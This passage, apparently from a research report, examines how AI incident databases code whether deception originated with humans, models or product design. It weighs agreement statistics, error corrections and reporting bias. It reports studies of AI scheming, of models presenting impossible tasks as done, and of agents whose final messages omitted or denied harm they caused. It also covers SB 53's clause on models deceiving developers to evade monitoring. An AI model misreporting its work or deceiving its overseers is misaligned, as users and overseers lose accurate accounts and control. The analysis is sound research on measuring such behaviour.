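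The causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models, and all eight beat the human baseline "comfortably". This is weaker support for automating the coding of origin than it seems, because the repository measured causal agreement as the percentage of exact matches, with no correction for chance, and pooled the Entity, Intent and Timing fields into a single score based on 30 ratings.

Pooling agreement across the three fields can hide disagreement about Entity, because Timing is nearly always the same. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment, so two reviewers would almost always agree on that field. If they matched on all ten incidents for Timing, eight for Intent and five for Entity, their pooled agreement would be 23 out of 30, or 77%, even though they agreed on who or what caused the harm only half the time. Pooled agreement could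 reach 80% with only four of the ten Entity codes matching, if the other two fields matched perfectly.

The comparison between models and people also favors the models, because the human baseline measures how often two fallible reviewers agree with each other, while each model's score measures how often it agrees with the consensus those reviewers reached after discussion. Suppose that each reviewer and the model gets 80% of two-option ratings right, that their errors are independent, and that the consensus is always right. The reviewers will agree with each other on 68% of ratings (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while the model will agree with the consensus on 80%, so the model will seem more accurate than the reviewers even though they are equally accurate.

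The repository's team improved the EU ratings by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every taxonomy. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The team plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

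Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Consistency is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model could repeat the same mistake on every run, such as coding the software as the source of the deception in every voice-clone fraud.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on the tracker's website that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. The pilot supports that, but the experts' agreement with each other on harm severity was only 0.31. The pooled causal score doesn't show whether the experts or the models can code Entity reliably.

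### Tests of harm, responses and strength of evidence

Other teams have tested agreement on larger samples, and two of those tests involved deception directly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues asked people to score posts for evidence of scheming. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether models had answered software engineering requests deceptively.

The remaining three covered incidents more generally. Mylius spot-checked automated severity ratings of AIID incidents, and Abercrombie and colleagues tested a taxonomy of harms on incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified how companies, courts and others responded to incidents in the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor.

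| Test | What the coders judged | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Evidence of scheming, from 0 to 9 | 52 posts | Weighted kappa 0.70 | 0.77 for the best of nine models |
| Liu and colleagues, impossible requests | Deceptive, honest or mistaken | 50 responses | 92% | 92% for the chosen model |
| Liu and colleagues, requests to mislead others | Deceptive or honest | 50 responses | 90% | 96% for the chosen model |
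| Mylius | Severity of harm | Spot checks | Not tested | About 20% of incidents off by one or two points |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Types of harm | 39 incidents | Krippendorff's alpha; no value in the main text | Not tested |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents | 300 records | Pooled kappa 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

The scheming score partly depends on origin, because the rubric gives low scores to jailbreaks and user misuse. But it also reflects how severe the behaviour was and how credible the post looked. Two reviewers could both give a post a 3, one because they suspected role play and the other because they suspected an ordinary error, and the test would count this as perfect agreement.

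Weighted kappa also gives little weight to the most important disagreement in that study, which is whether a post counts as an incident. A post needed at least a 5 to count, so reviewers who gave it a 4 and a 5 were split on this. On a scale from 0 to 9, the quadratic version gives that gap only 1/81 of the maximum penalty. About three quarters of the final 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter scorer could have excluded many of them. Reporting the percentage of posts that both reviewers placed on the same side of the cutoff would also have been useful.

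The choice of posts may have helped the reviewers as well. Shaffer Shane and colleagues included examples of each behaviour they sought and posts they thought showed no evidence of it. Clear examples are easier to score than posts drawn at random from the 183,420 that passed the first filter. As in the MIT pilot, the best model's 0.77 measures its agreement with a human consensus, usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, so it does not prove that the model was better than either reviewer.

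### The closest test to origin

SWE-DeceptionBench comes closest to separating human-originated from model-originated deception. In its "Active Deception" tasks, the user makes an impossible or contradictory request, such as to prove from a few tests that a system has no defects. Nobody asks the model to lie, and it counts as deceptive if it recognises the problem but still presents the request as achievable. In the "Passive Deception" tasks, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone.

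In one passive task, a user asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write a report claiming that a failed software deployment had succeeded, and the model did so. The benchmark counts this as a deceptive response. The origin of the deception is coded as human because the user decided on the falsehood.

The scenario determined who had introduced the deception, so the 92% and 90% agreement of the two researchers who checked the labels concerns only how the model responded. Coders of real incidents would have to work out who introduced the deception by reconstructing the request, often from a news story that omits it.

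The researchers also had each model write out its reasoning for the active tasks in a separate field, where they could look for signs that it had noticed the contradiction. This makes deception much easier to distinguish from error than it would be in most incident reports, although written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer. The automatic judge classified only about 2% of responses to the active tasks as mistakes when users added no reward or pressure, so the researchers may have had few chances to confuse an error with a lie.

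Liu and colleagues report this human agreement as percentages, and the corresponding kappa depends on how often the researchers used each label. If both had called 64% of the passive responses deceptive, roughly the rate across the whole benchmark, 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. If both had called 95% deceptive, 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. The first case is much more plausible, but a table of the two researchers' labels would let readers calculate the actual kappa.

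### When categories or coders are too familiar

The AIAAIC test had many more coders than the others. Between February and April 2024, volunteers produced over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. Like kappa, alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, but it can handle any number of coders and missing data.

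The group revised the definitions between rounds, which is sensible when building a taxonomy but makes the rounds a poor test of how well strangers can use it. Agreement might rise because the definitions have improved, or because the volunteers have learned one another's habits. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. The taxonomy also covers harms, so even perfect agreement would not show whether a person or a model originated a deception.

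Popchanovska and colleagues used a stronger design, in which two annotators labelled 300 records without seeing each other's answers or the language model's. The team drew the sample so that rare categories appeared at least ten times where possible, and calculated kappa separately for each of the 32 categories.

The pooled kappa of 0.76 is "substantial", but the kappa for "Conflict of Interest Protections" was only 0.17. Across all categories, the annotators gave exactly the same set of labels to 81 of the 300 records. In a study of origin, a single kappa could similarly hide disagreement about the harder cases if most of the sample were obvious scams.

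The annotators read lists of responses that a language model had extracted from news articles, not the articles themselves. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, another model rated 87% as faithful to the source. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such details matter even more when coding origin, because "The company said the chatbot acted alone" is weaker evidence than "The chatbot acted alone". Two coders who saw only the shortened version could agree on an unjustified code.

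### Automated classification

People cannot code every incident by hand as the databases grow, so researchers often need to know whether a language model can do it well enough. Mylius developed a pipeline and applied it to the AIID's reports, using two requests to a Claude Sonnet model for each incident. In the first, the model summarised the reports, identified harms and assigned the MIT codes. In the second, it rated severity using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had contributed to mistakes.

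The pipeline also stored a short justification for each decision. A researcher studying origin can use it to see whether the model assigned "AI" because a system had misled its user or because a headline mentioned an AI scam. However, the spot checks concerned severity, so their 20% figure is not an error rate for the Entity and Intent codes.

An automated coder's overall accuracy can hide large differences between categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. They estimated each category's precision, the share of incidents given that label that belonged there. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, to 13% for weaknesses in how systems store and search text as numbers.

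The models did badly where categories overlapped. Precision was only 31% for incidents in which a system exposed its hidden instructions, partly because attackers often extract those instructions to write a better prompt injection. Origin codes overlap similarly when a fraudster prompts a chatbot that then makes up details of its own.

None of the direct precision checks covered the 342 AIAAIC incidents, which are news summaries rather than technical security reports. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the results to deception, because most of the evidence in the public databases also comes from the news.

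A code for model-originated deception would need its own check, because a coder can be accurate overall and still often be wrong when it applies that code. In an invented set of 1,000 deceptions, 900 originate with humans and 100 with models. An automated coder labels 95% of the human cases correctly and the other 45 as "model". It also labels 80 of the model cases correctly. Its overall accuracy is 93.5%, but 45 of its 125 "model" labels, or 36%, are wrong.

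### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

A high kappa can also come from a weak test. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy of failures in AI systems. Bajaj classified 50 incidents, and an engineer at Meta independently classified 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. The engineer saw the definitions and incident descriptions but none of Bajaj's labels.

The small sample is one reason for caution. Twenty matches out of 20 would not be very surprising even if the two agreed only 86% of the time in the long run. That would still be good overall agreement, but the sample covered five classes, so each had only a handful of incidents.

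The engineer had also written a paper that Bajaj's study cites as related work, which Bajaj discloses. People who work on the same problem may share assumptions that are missing from the written definitions. In two cases involving false legal advice or citations, the cause suggested one class and the consequence another, and both coders classified by the consequence. Bajaj takes such matches as strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous, but a coder from another field might have classified by the cause.

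Another weak design is to show reviewers the existing labels and ask whether they agree. This quickly finds obvious mistakes in a database, but it is a poor test of agreement because a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen. For example, seeing "AI, intentional" next to a voice-clone fraud gives a reviewer a reason to think of the cloning program as the cause.

Lambros and Wilson handled this better by having their reviewer judge each of 1,200 incidents from the text alone before seeing the three models' votes and making a final decision. The final decisions may be more accurate because the votes could draw attention to something the reviewer had missed. But only the initial judgements are independent of the models, so a study of agreement should use those.

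### A study of agreement on origin

A better study would sample incidents by their probable origin. In the invented example of 100 deceptions, at least one coder used the model code for only 20 incidents. With so few, the true agreement on that code could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 76%, though the observed figure was 57%. Around 100 such incidents would reduce the uncertainty to roughly ten percentage points either way. A random sample would need about 500 deceptions to include that many, and more than 800 to include as many for the design code.

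Nobody knows the origins before the coding starts, but existing labels and collections offer good leads. A sample of 400 incidents might look like this:

| Probable code | Where to look | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human | AIID frauds with the MIT codes Human and intentional | 100 |
| Model | False progress reports posted on X; METR's catalogue of agent incidents | 100 |
| Design | AIID and AIAAIC cases about personas, companion apps and product claims | 100 |
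| Error, no deception or undetermined | Invented legal citations, openly destructive agents, fakes with no known purpose | 100 |

The last group is needed so that coders can't assume every case is a deception. Each source should also supply several kinds of cases. If every screenshot from X showed a model-originated deception, coders could guess the answer from the format. To prevent this, the sample should include jailbreaks, jokes and ordinary errors from X, as well as some model-originated cases from the news.

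Six coders could share the work, with two assigned to each incident and the pairs changing throughout. They should have had no part in writing the definitions and no close ties to the people who did. After practising on a separate set of incidents, they would work from the full reports without seeing one another's codes, the database's labels or which group each incident came from. The organisers would freeze the definitions before the test and save every answer before any discussion. Because the pairs change, Krippendorff's alpha would be a better overall measure of agreement than Cohen's kappa.

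At 20 minutes per incident, 800 separate codings would take about 270 hours. That is manageable, given that the AIAAIC group had already spent hundreds of hours developing its taxonomy.

The coders would first decide whether there was a deception and then choose its origin. The study should report agreement on each decision separately, since two people may agree about who was responsible for a false statement but disagree about whether it was a lie or a mistake. It should also publish the full table of matches and mismatches and the specific agreement for every code, including "undetermined", because coders could reach high overall agreement by overusing that code.

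A sample with equal groups would exaggerate how often the rare codes occur. To estimate agreement in the AIID, the researchers would have to leave out the cases from X and METR and weight the AIID cases by how common each group is in the database.

The researchers should also decide in advance how they will handle a poor result. For example, they might require 70% specific agreement before publishing a separate count for any code. If coders recognised human-originated deception reliably but kept confusing "model" with "design", the researchers could combine those two in their statistics and keep the original codes for later study. If coders mainly confused "model" with "error", combining the origins would not help, and the researchers would need to revise the definition of deception.

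Two other coders could reclassify 100 of the AIID incidents using only the database's short descriptions. In a case like Wongbandue's, they might agree with each other and still miss the role of the product's design. Comparing their codes with those based on the full reports would show how much reading the attached articles changes the result.

Researchers should test an automated coder the same way, on incidents that weren't used to write its instructions. They should compare its codes with each person's original codes and with the consensus, and report its precision separately for each origin.

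Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because every coder might trust the same misleading headline. The test should therefore include about 50 incidents in which a log, a prompt or a court finding later established whether a human or a model originated the deception. The organisers would give coders only the early news reports and count how often they chose the right code or sensibly left the case undetermined.

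## Estimating shares and trends from coded incidents

Suppose a research team codes 1,000 deceptions from a public database and finds that models originated 12% of them. That figure could be a bad estimate of the share of all deceptions that models originate, because the coders may have miscoded some cases and many deceptions never entered the database. Testing the coders on cases with known answers can help correct for the miscoding, but not for the missing cases.

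### Correcting a share for coding errors

Two numbers describe how well coders use the model code. Sensitivity is the share of truly model-originated deceptions that they code as "model". Specificity is the share of all other deceptions to which they give some other code. The share they observe is a mixture of correct and false model codes:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

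Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed share of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, it falls to 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. The table shows this effect on the 120 model codes in the team's 1,000 deceptions, keeping sensitivity at 0.80.

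| Specificity | Estimated true share | Wrong codes among the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13.9% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9.3% | 45 |
| 0.90 | 2.9% | 97 |
| 0.88 | 0% | 120 |

Specificity matters this much because most deceptions in the database are not model-originated. If specificity is below 0.88, the formula gives a negative share, which suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Sensitivity has less influence. With specificity at 0.95, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the estimated share from 9.3% to 12.7%.

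Measuring the error rates is the hard part. An agreement study could estimate them from its incidents of known origin. Suppose 40 of those incidents were not model-originated and the coders labeled two of them "model". Their estimated specificity would be 0.95, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.99. The corrected share could then be anything from zero to about 13.5%. Measuring specificity to within two percentage points would take around 450 incidents known not to be model-originated.

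Those cases are also probably easier to code than the average news story, because courts and investigators tend to settle disputes that are serious or well documented. Coders probably also recognise the origin of a deepfake advertisement more reliably than that of a false chatbot answer. Measuring the error rates separately for each type of case would be safer than applying one pair of rates to a whole database.

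Coding errors can create false trends too. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90 between two years, the observed model share would rise from 12% to 16.5% even though the true share stayed at 9.3%. This could happen when a research team replaces the language model that does its coding. The team can prevent this by recoding the older incidents with the new model before comparing years.

### Bounds

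A team that doesn't know its error rates can still calculate how much the disputed cases could change its result. Kumar and colleagues did this for the share of agent incidents in their registry that involved realised harm, not just demonstrated harm. As coded, that share is 124 of the 380 records in which an agent acted, or 33%.

Moving every contested record with harm out of that group and every contested record without harm into it gives the lowest possible share, 27%. The opposite moves give the highest, 42%. Dropping the contested records gives 32%, which is close to the original figure only because it assumes that the contested records resemble the others.

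The same method works for the origin of deception, especially if coders use "undetermined" as often as they should. In a hypothetical set of 100 deceptions, coders mark 60 as human, 12 as model, 8 as design and 20 as undetermined. Models therefore originated between 12% and 32% of the deceptions. If 5 of the 12 model codes are contested, the lower bound falls to 7%. A team that dropped the undetermined cases would report 15% and hide this uncertainty.

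Bounds are often too wide to be very useful, and they rely on the uncontested codes being correct. The correction formula accounts for unnoticed errors, but it needs a large set of cases with known answers. Nobody has one yet, so bounds are more practical for now.

Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 of 336 records involving generative systems, or 24%. The usual formula for sampling error gives an interval of 20% to 29%. Records from the same website may not be independent, and treating each website's records as a block widens the interval to 15% to 38%. Neither method accounts for how the incidents were selected. Excluding the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%.

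### Deceptions that never enter a database

The ten largest sources matter because of how the registry's records became public. Across the full catalogue, only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and safety failures. The overall realised-harm rate of 38% therefore mostly reflects how many records of each type Kumar and colleagues collected. The share of deceptions that models originated likewise depends on which records are collected.

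The OECD monitor takes its incidents from what the OECD calls "reputable international news outlets", and the AIID also depends mostly on news. A deepfake of a politician makes a good news story because readers know the face, the clip is easy to show, and someone has usually complained in public. An agent that falsely reports that it finished a task leaves a few lines in a log. Its user may never notice, may repair the damage in an hour, or may work for a company that forbids sharing the log.

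Shaffer Shane and colleagues report, without giving a number, that the AIID held "only a small fraction" of the scheming-related incidents they found on X in the same period. Part of the gap exists because many of the incidents did too little harm to qualify for the AIID, so more thorough searching would not add them. An estimate of the model share based on the database would miss these incidents as well as any that searches failed to find.

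If people and models each originated 10,000 deceptions in a year, a database might capture one in 100 of the human cases but only one in 1,000 of the model cases. It would then contain 100 human cases and 10 model cases. Even with perfect coding, models would account for only 9% of the recorded cases, although they originated half of all the deceptions. A researcher who knew that human cases were ten times as likely to be recorded could correct the figure, but nobody has measured the actual ratio.

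Adding the incidents from X would not solve the problem, because X has its own biases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that many of its users are technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and uses in health care, education and government under-represented. The model share in a combined dataset would also depend largely on how many posts the researchers chose to screen.

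Another idea comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If two databases found incidents independently, their overlap could likewise suggest how many both had missed. Kumar and colleagues had 115 duplicates but warn against using them this way, because their sources overlap and were not random samples. According to the AI Incident Database's own analysis of news coverage, the total number of incidents also "cannot be extrapolated" from its records.

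### Opposite findings on malice and victims

Which incidents a study includes can reverse its main conclusion. Li and colleagues studied generative AI and found that malicious use was the most common failure and that non-users were the main victims. They contrast these results with earlier work by Velázquez and colleagues on 639 incident reports about AI of all kinds, which found that most harms were not malicious and that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Both studies found that harms to autonomy were the most common type.

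Li and colleagues think the technology explains the difference. This is plausible, since people can use a fake video to target someone who has never used the software that made it. They also cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues, which found that most harms affected people who had not interacted with the system. But the methods also differed, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand. Applying one codebook to incidents involving generative and older systems, drawn from the same databases and years, would show how much of the difference comes from the technology.

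De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) later made a different selection from the AIID in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They started with all 1,256 incidents up to November 2025 and used GPT-5 to pick out 286 that happened at work. They could match 214 of these to tasks in a survey where workers had said which traits they wanted from an AI system for each task, such as being practical rather than imaginative. GPT-5 then judged whether the system in each incident had shown the opposite trait and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

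By this method, 83% of the workplace incidents stemmed from a mismatch between what workers wanted and what they got. That figure isn't comparable to the 40% for malicious use in Li and colleagues' data. The study covers only workplaces, so it excludes scams that reach people at home, and its question about traits doesn't cover whether anyone acted maliciously. For example, a fabricated legal citation can count as the work of an overly imaginative system, whether or not the lawyer knew it was false.

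The choice of field matters even within a single study. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, has one field for whether harm came from the provider's intended use or from misuse, and another for where the harm first arose. In the second field, the "human interaction" value includes both deception and exploitation by a user. A researcher who used the share of incidents with that value as evidence about deceptive models would also be counting some cases of fraud by users.

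### Rising human and agent counts

According to MIT, the shares of incidents attributed to humans and labeled intentional in its tracker both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew, while the share involving failures from lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, up steeply since 2022.

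These changes are consistent with each other, and the human share of reported incidents probably did rise. A change of coder is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same pipeline classified the incidents from every year. But the AIID's analysis of news coverage found a strong shift towards reporting on generative AI, and a change in what journalists cover would change the shares even if people behaved as before. The tracker's Entity field is also only a rough guide to whether a human or a model originated the deception.

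The rising human share does not show that models are deceiving people less, because shares must add up to 100%. If a database grew from 50 human and 50 model deceptions to 300 and 100, the model share would halve while the number of model-originated deceptions doubled.

The counts from X point in a different direction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of their five-month collection:

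| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The increase in incidents can't be explained just by people complaining more about AI. The number of screened posts grew 1.7-fold, but the proportion that contained credible evidence nearly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, which accounts for most of the increase. The rise in daily incidents is also far too large to be chance (*p* is about 5 in a trillion).

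However, a significance test can't distinguish worse behaviour from better evidence or greater use. Several popular agent products and models came out during those months, including the OpenClaw framework in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. People may have given agents more work, and may also have learned to include a screenshot of the session when they complained. Because most of the incidents only just met the threshold, modestly better screenshots could have lifted many posts over it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and call for more work to separate them.

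A third increase comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They used AI agents to search the web for reports of agents causing harm, checked the reports against more detailed sources, and kept 199 incidents for further study. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59 over the same periods, about a 1.4-fold increase in the monthly rate.

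The search may have found recent events more easily than old ones, but this would presumably affect both groups. A change in what companies disclose is a better alternative explanation for the difference. The paper's numbers imply that about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from AI companies' own evaluations, which become public only if the company publishes them. Even if all 27 dated from 2026, the other 50 from that year would still far exceed the 13 from the year before, so disclosure can explain only part of the rise.

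Deception accounted for little of the increase. Among the 72 incidents that harmed someone in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues found that the leading causes were actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and high-impact actions that nobody had to approve. They attributed only 6 of the full 199 incidents to fabrication, in which an agent states false facts that someone relies on. Six cases over two years are too few to establish a trend, and some may have been errors rather than deception.

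### Separating exposure from harm

None of the three trends accounts for exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. A doubling of false progress reports would be bad news if agent use had stayed the same, but good news if it was five times as high. TIME reported that Mylius has been working with the AIID and a volunteer task force on a way to interpret noisy incident data using methods from disease surveillance.

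*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats an incident count as a mixture of how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. An analyst begins with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?", then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each grew.

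The main example concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
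| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

Total harm rose while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". They call the pattern "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they put the probability at 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable", which means the trends are too weak to tell apart.

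The raw AIID count would have been badly misleading. A language model matched two AIID incidents from 2024 and 12 from 2025 to the question. Its estimate of how many harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries summarised very many cases.

The improvement depends heavily on one company's figures, though. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of conversations by the proportion of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's published results and applied to every chatbot. Harm per exposure fell because OpenAI reported better responses from newer models. If companion apps did not improve as much, the overall risk fell by less than they estimated. An outside sample of conversations from several companies would support the claim much better.

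This framework would be easiest to apply to some cases of design-originated deception, because companies and market researchers publish user numbers. Character.AI had about 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A 1.6-fold rise in cases of people mistaking its characters for humans would therefore leave the rate per user roughly unchanged, provided reporting habits stayed the same.

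For model-originated deception, a suitable question would be how many of the tasks that coding agents report as finished each month have false reports. Only the AI companies have the logs to answer this, so nobody else can tell whether the number of tasks reported as finished grew more or less than 4.9-fold between October and March.

Human-originated deception is harder to measure because fraudsters don't publish how many people they try to deceive, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams for this reason. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by measuring exposure with a broad population instead of the people criminals had targeted. They rightly regard this as a weak denominator, because it would not change if criminals made ten times as many calls to the same population.

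### Rerunning incidents to get a denominator

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown exposure by rerunning reported incidents. They built 108 offline replications, nearly all with a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the original report. In one replication, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests wipe the live database; in its control, the same tests use a temporary database. Five current models attempted each version three times. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls.

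A program checked files, databases and messages to decide whether harm had occurred, so the result did not depend on the agents' own accounts. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). Unlike the 698 incidents from X, these totals include sessions in which the agent reported the harm.

These figures are still not rates of model-originated deception. The denominator includes only sessions in which something had already gone wrong, and Wang and colleagues chose the scenarios because agents had caused harm in similar ones. Their figure also combines denying the harm with failing to mention it, and an agent may fail to mention it because it has no record that anything went wrong. In 164 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent never identified the hazard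 in its own text before acting, although earlier output from its tools had shown the hazard in 64 of them. Before choosing "model" over "error", a coder would need to check whether the truth was available to the agent by the time of its final message.

Because the replications stay the same, researchers can also use them to test whether newer models do better under equal conditions. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of them. It caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications. The comparison leaves out 30 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a set-up error, so the full set might have given a different result.

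One model's improvement can't explain a sevenfold rise in reported incidents, but it suggests that increased use of agents is a more credible explanation than a general decline in their behaviour. Researchers could measure a trend in deception by giving each new model the same set of tasks and counting its false reports of success.

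## What wrong attribution does to research and policy

A model that reports its failures honestly would help programmers, but it wouldn't help a family that sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Researchers and regulators have to choose which of these problems to work on, and they might base that choice partly on counts of incidents by origin. Wrong codes could lead them to pay for a remedy that can't work and leave the party that could have prevented the deception under no pressure to change.

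### Remedies for each origin

Remedies for human-originated deception have to work even if the deceiver switches to another tool. Police can pursue the people who run a scam, platforms can close their accounts, and banks can call customers back on a known number before releasing large transfers. Provenance records, which let others check how a file was made, could help viewers reject a fake video. Li and colleagues recommend such records, along with software that detects synthetic content, partly because of the deepfake scams in their data.

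Some researchers have doubts about this approach. Ding and Suresh point out that being able to detect a fake sexual image does not make it harmless, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the bottleneck for misinformation is distribution, not creation. These are good objections for sexual images and misinformation, but they are weaker for fraud, because most victims would stop paying if they knew the caller was an impostor.

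Provenance records would not have helped the programmer whose agent failed to update one of 15 files, since the programmer already knew an agent had written the report. For model-originated deception, the developer can change the training so that the model is not penalized for admitting failure, test new models on tasks they cannot finish, and compare agents' reports with logs of what they did.

Correcting design-originated deception requires changes to the product, such as a plainer name, a notice that stays on the screen or the removal of a misleading badge. Consumer protection agencies can demand these changes without knowing how the model works.

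Some remedies work whether a human or a model originated the deception. Monitoring, for example, can catch both a user running a scam and an agent faking its results. Miscoding the origin does the least damage where such a remedy is available.

### Six wrong codes

With three origins, a coder can confuse them in six ways. The examples below are illustrations, not documented coding errors.

| True origin | Wrong code | Coder's mistake | Remedy it favours | Who escapes scrutiny |
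|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Human | Assuming that a user jailbroke a chatbot that lied unprompted | Banning users | The model's developer |
| Model | Design | Blaming the chat window for a cancellation fee that the model invented | Clearer notices | The model's developer |
| Human | Model | Following a headline about an "AI scam" | Retraining the voice-cloning model | The fraudster |
| Human | Design | Treating an order to call an unsafe battery safe as a poorly designed help page | Clearer notices | The managers who gave the order |
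| Design | Human | Assuming that the creator of "Emilie", the fictional psychiatrist, set out to cheat patients | Banning the creator | The platform that returns fictional doctors in searches |
| Design | Model | Attributing belief in Big sis Billie entirely to the chatbot's replies | Retraining the model | The people who chose the persona and check mark |

Coding a model's lie as human probably hinders prevention more than the other errors do. Fixing a model changes its behaviour for every user, so it can prevent more deception than arresting one fraudster. If the developer believes that users caused the problem, the model will keep misleading people who did nothing wrong.

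Miscoding a fraud as model-originated may matter more to researchers than to the police, who hear from victims directly and already know that a person took the money. A researcher who counted voice-clone frauds as lies by AI systems would greatly overestimate how often models deceive people, and might use the total to argue for research on scheming.

Confusing a product's design with its model matters less when one company controls both. Meta could have retrained Billie's model or removed the check mark, so either code would point to Meta. When a platform rents its model from another company, the same mistake sends the complaint to the wrong business.

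Coders can also mistake deception for honest error. A developer who accepts that classification may work on the model's general accuracy and leave in place the rewards that trained it to claim success falsely.

### Three reporting laws and one incident

Distinctions like those in incident databases already affect what AI companies must report, although the database codes themselves have no legal force. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of "frontier models" to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

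The statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth concerns deception and can apply before anyone is hurt, provided that four conditions hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer.
- It used them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
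- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The manner of the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

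The deception clause depends more on who did the deceiving than on who originated it. If a user instructs a model to hide its activity from the developer's monitors, the user originated the deception, but the incident might still qualify because the clause doesn't mention instructions. The exception for evaluations comes closest to a test of origin, since it excludes deception that testers set out to produce.

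SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as an event to report, but makes it an offence for the developer to deceive the public. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Violations of the law can cost up to $1 million each, according to The National Law Review.

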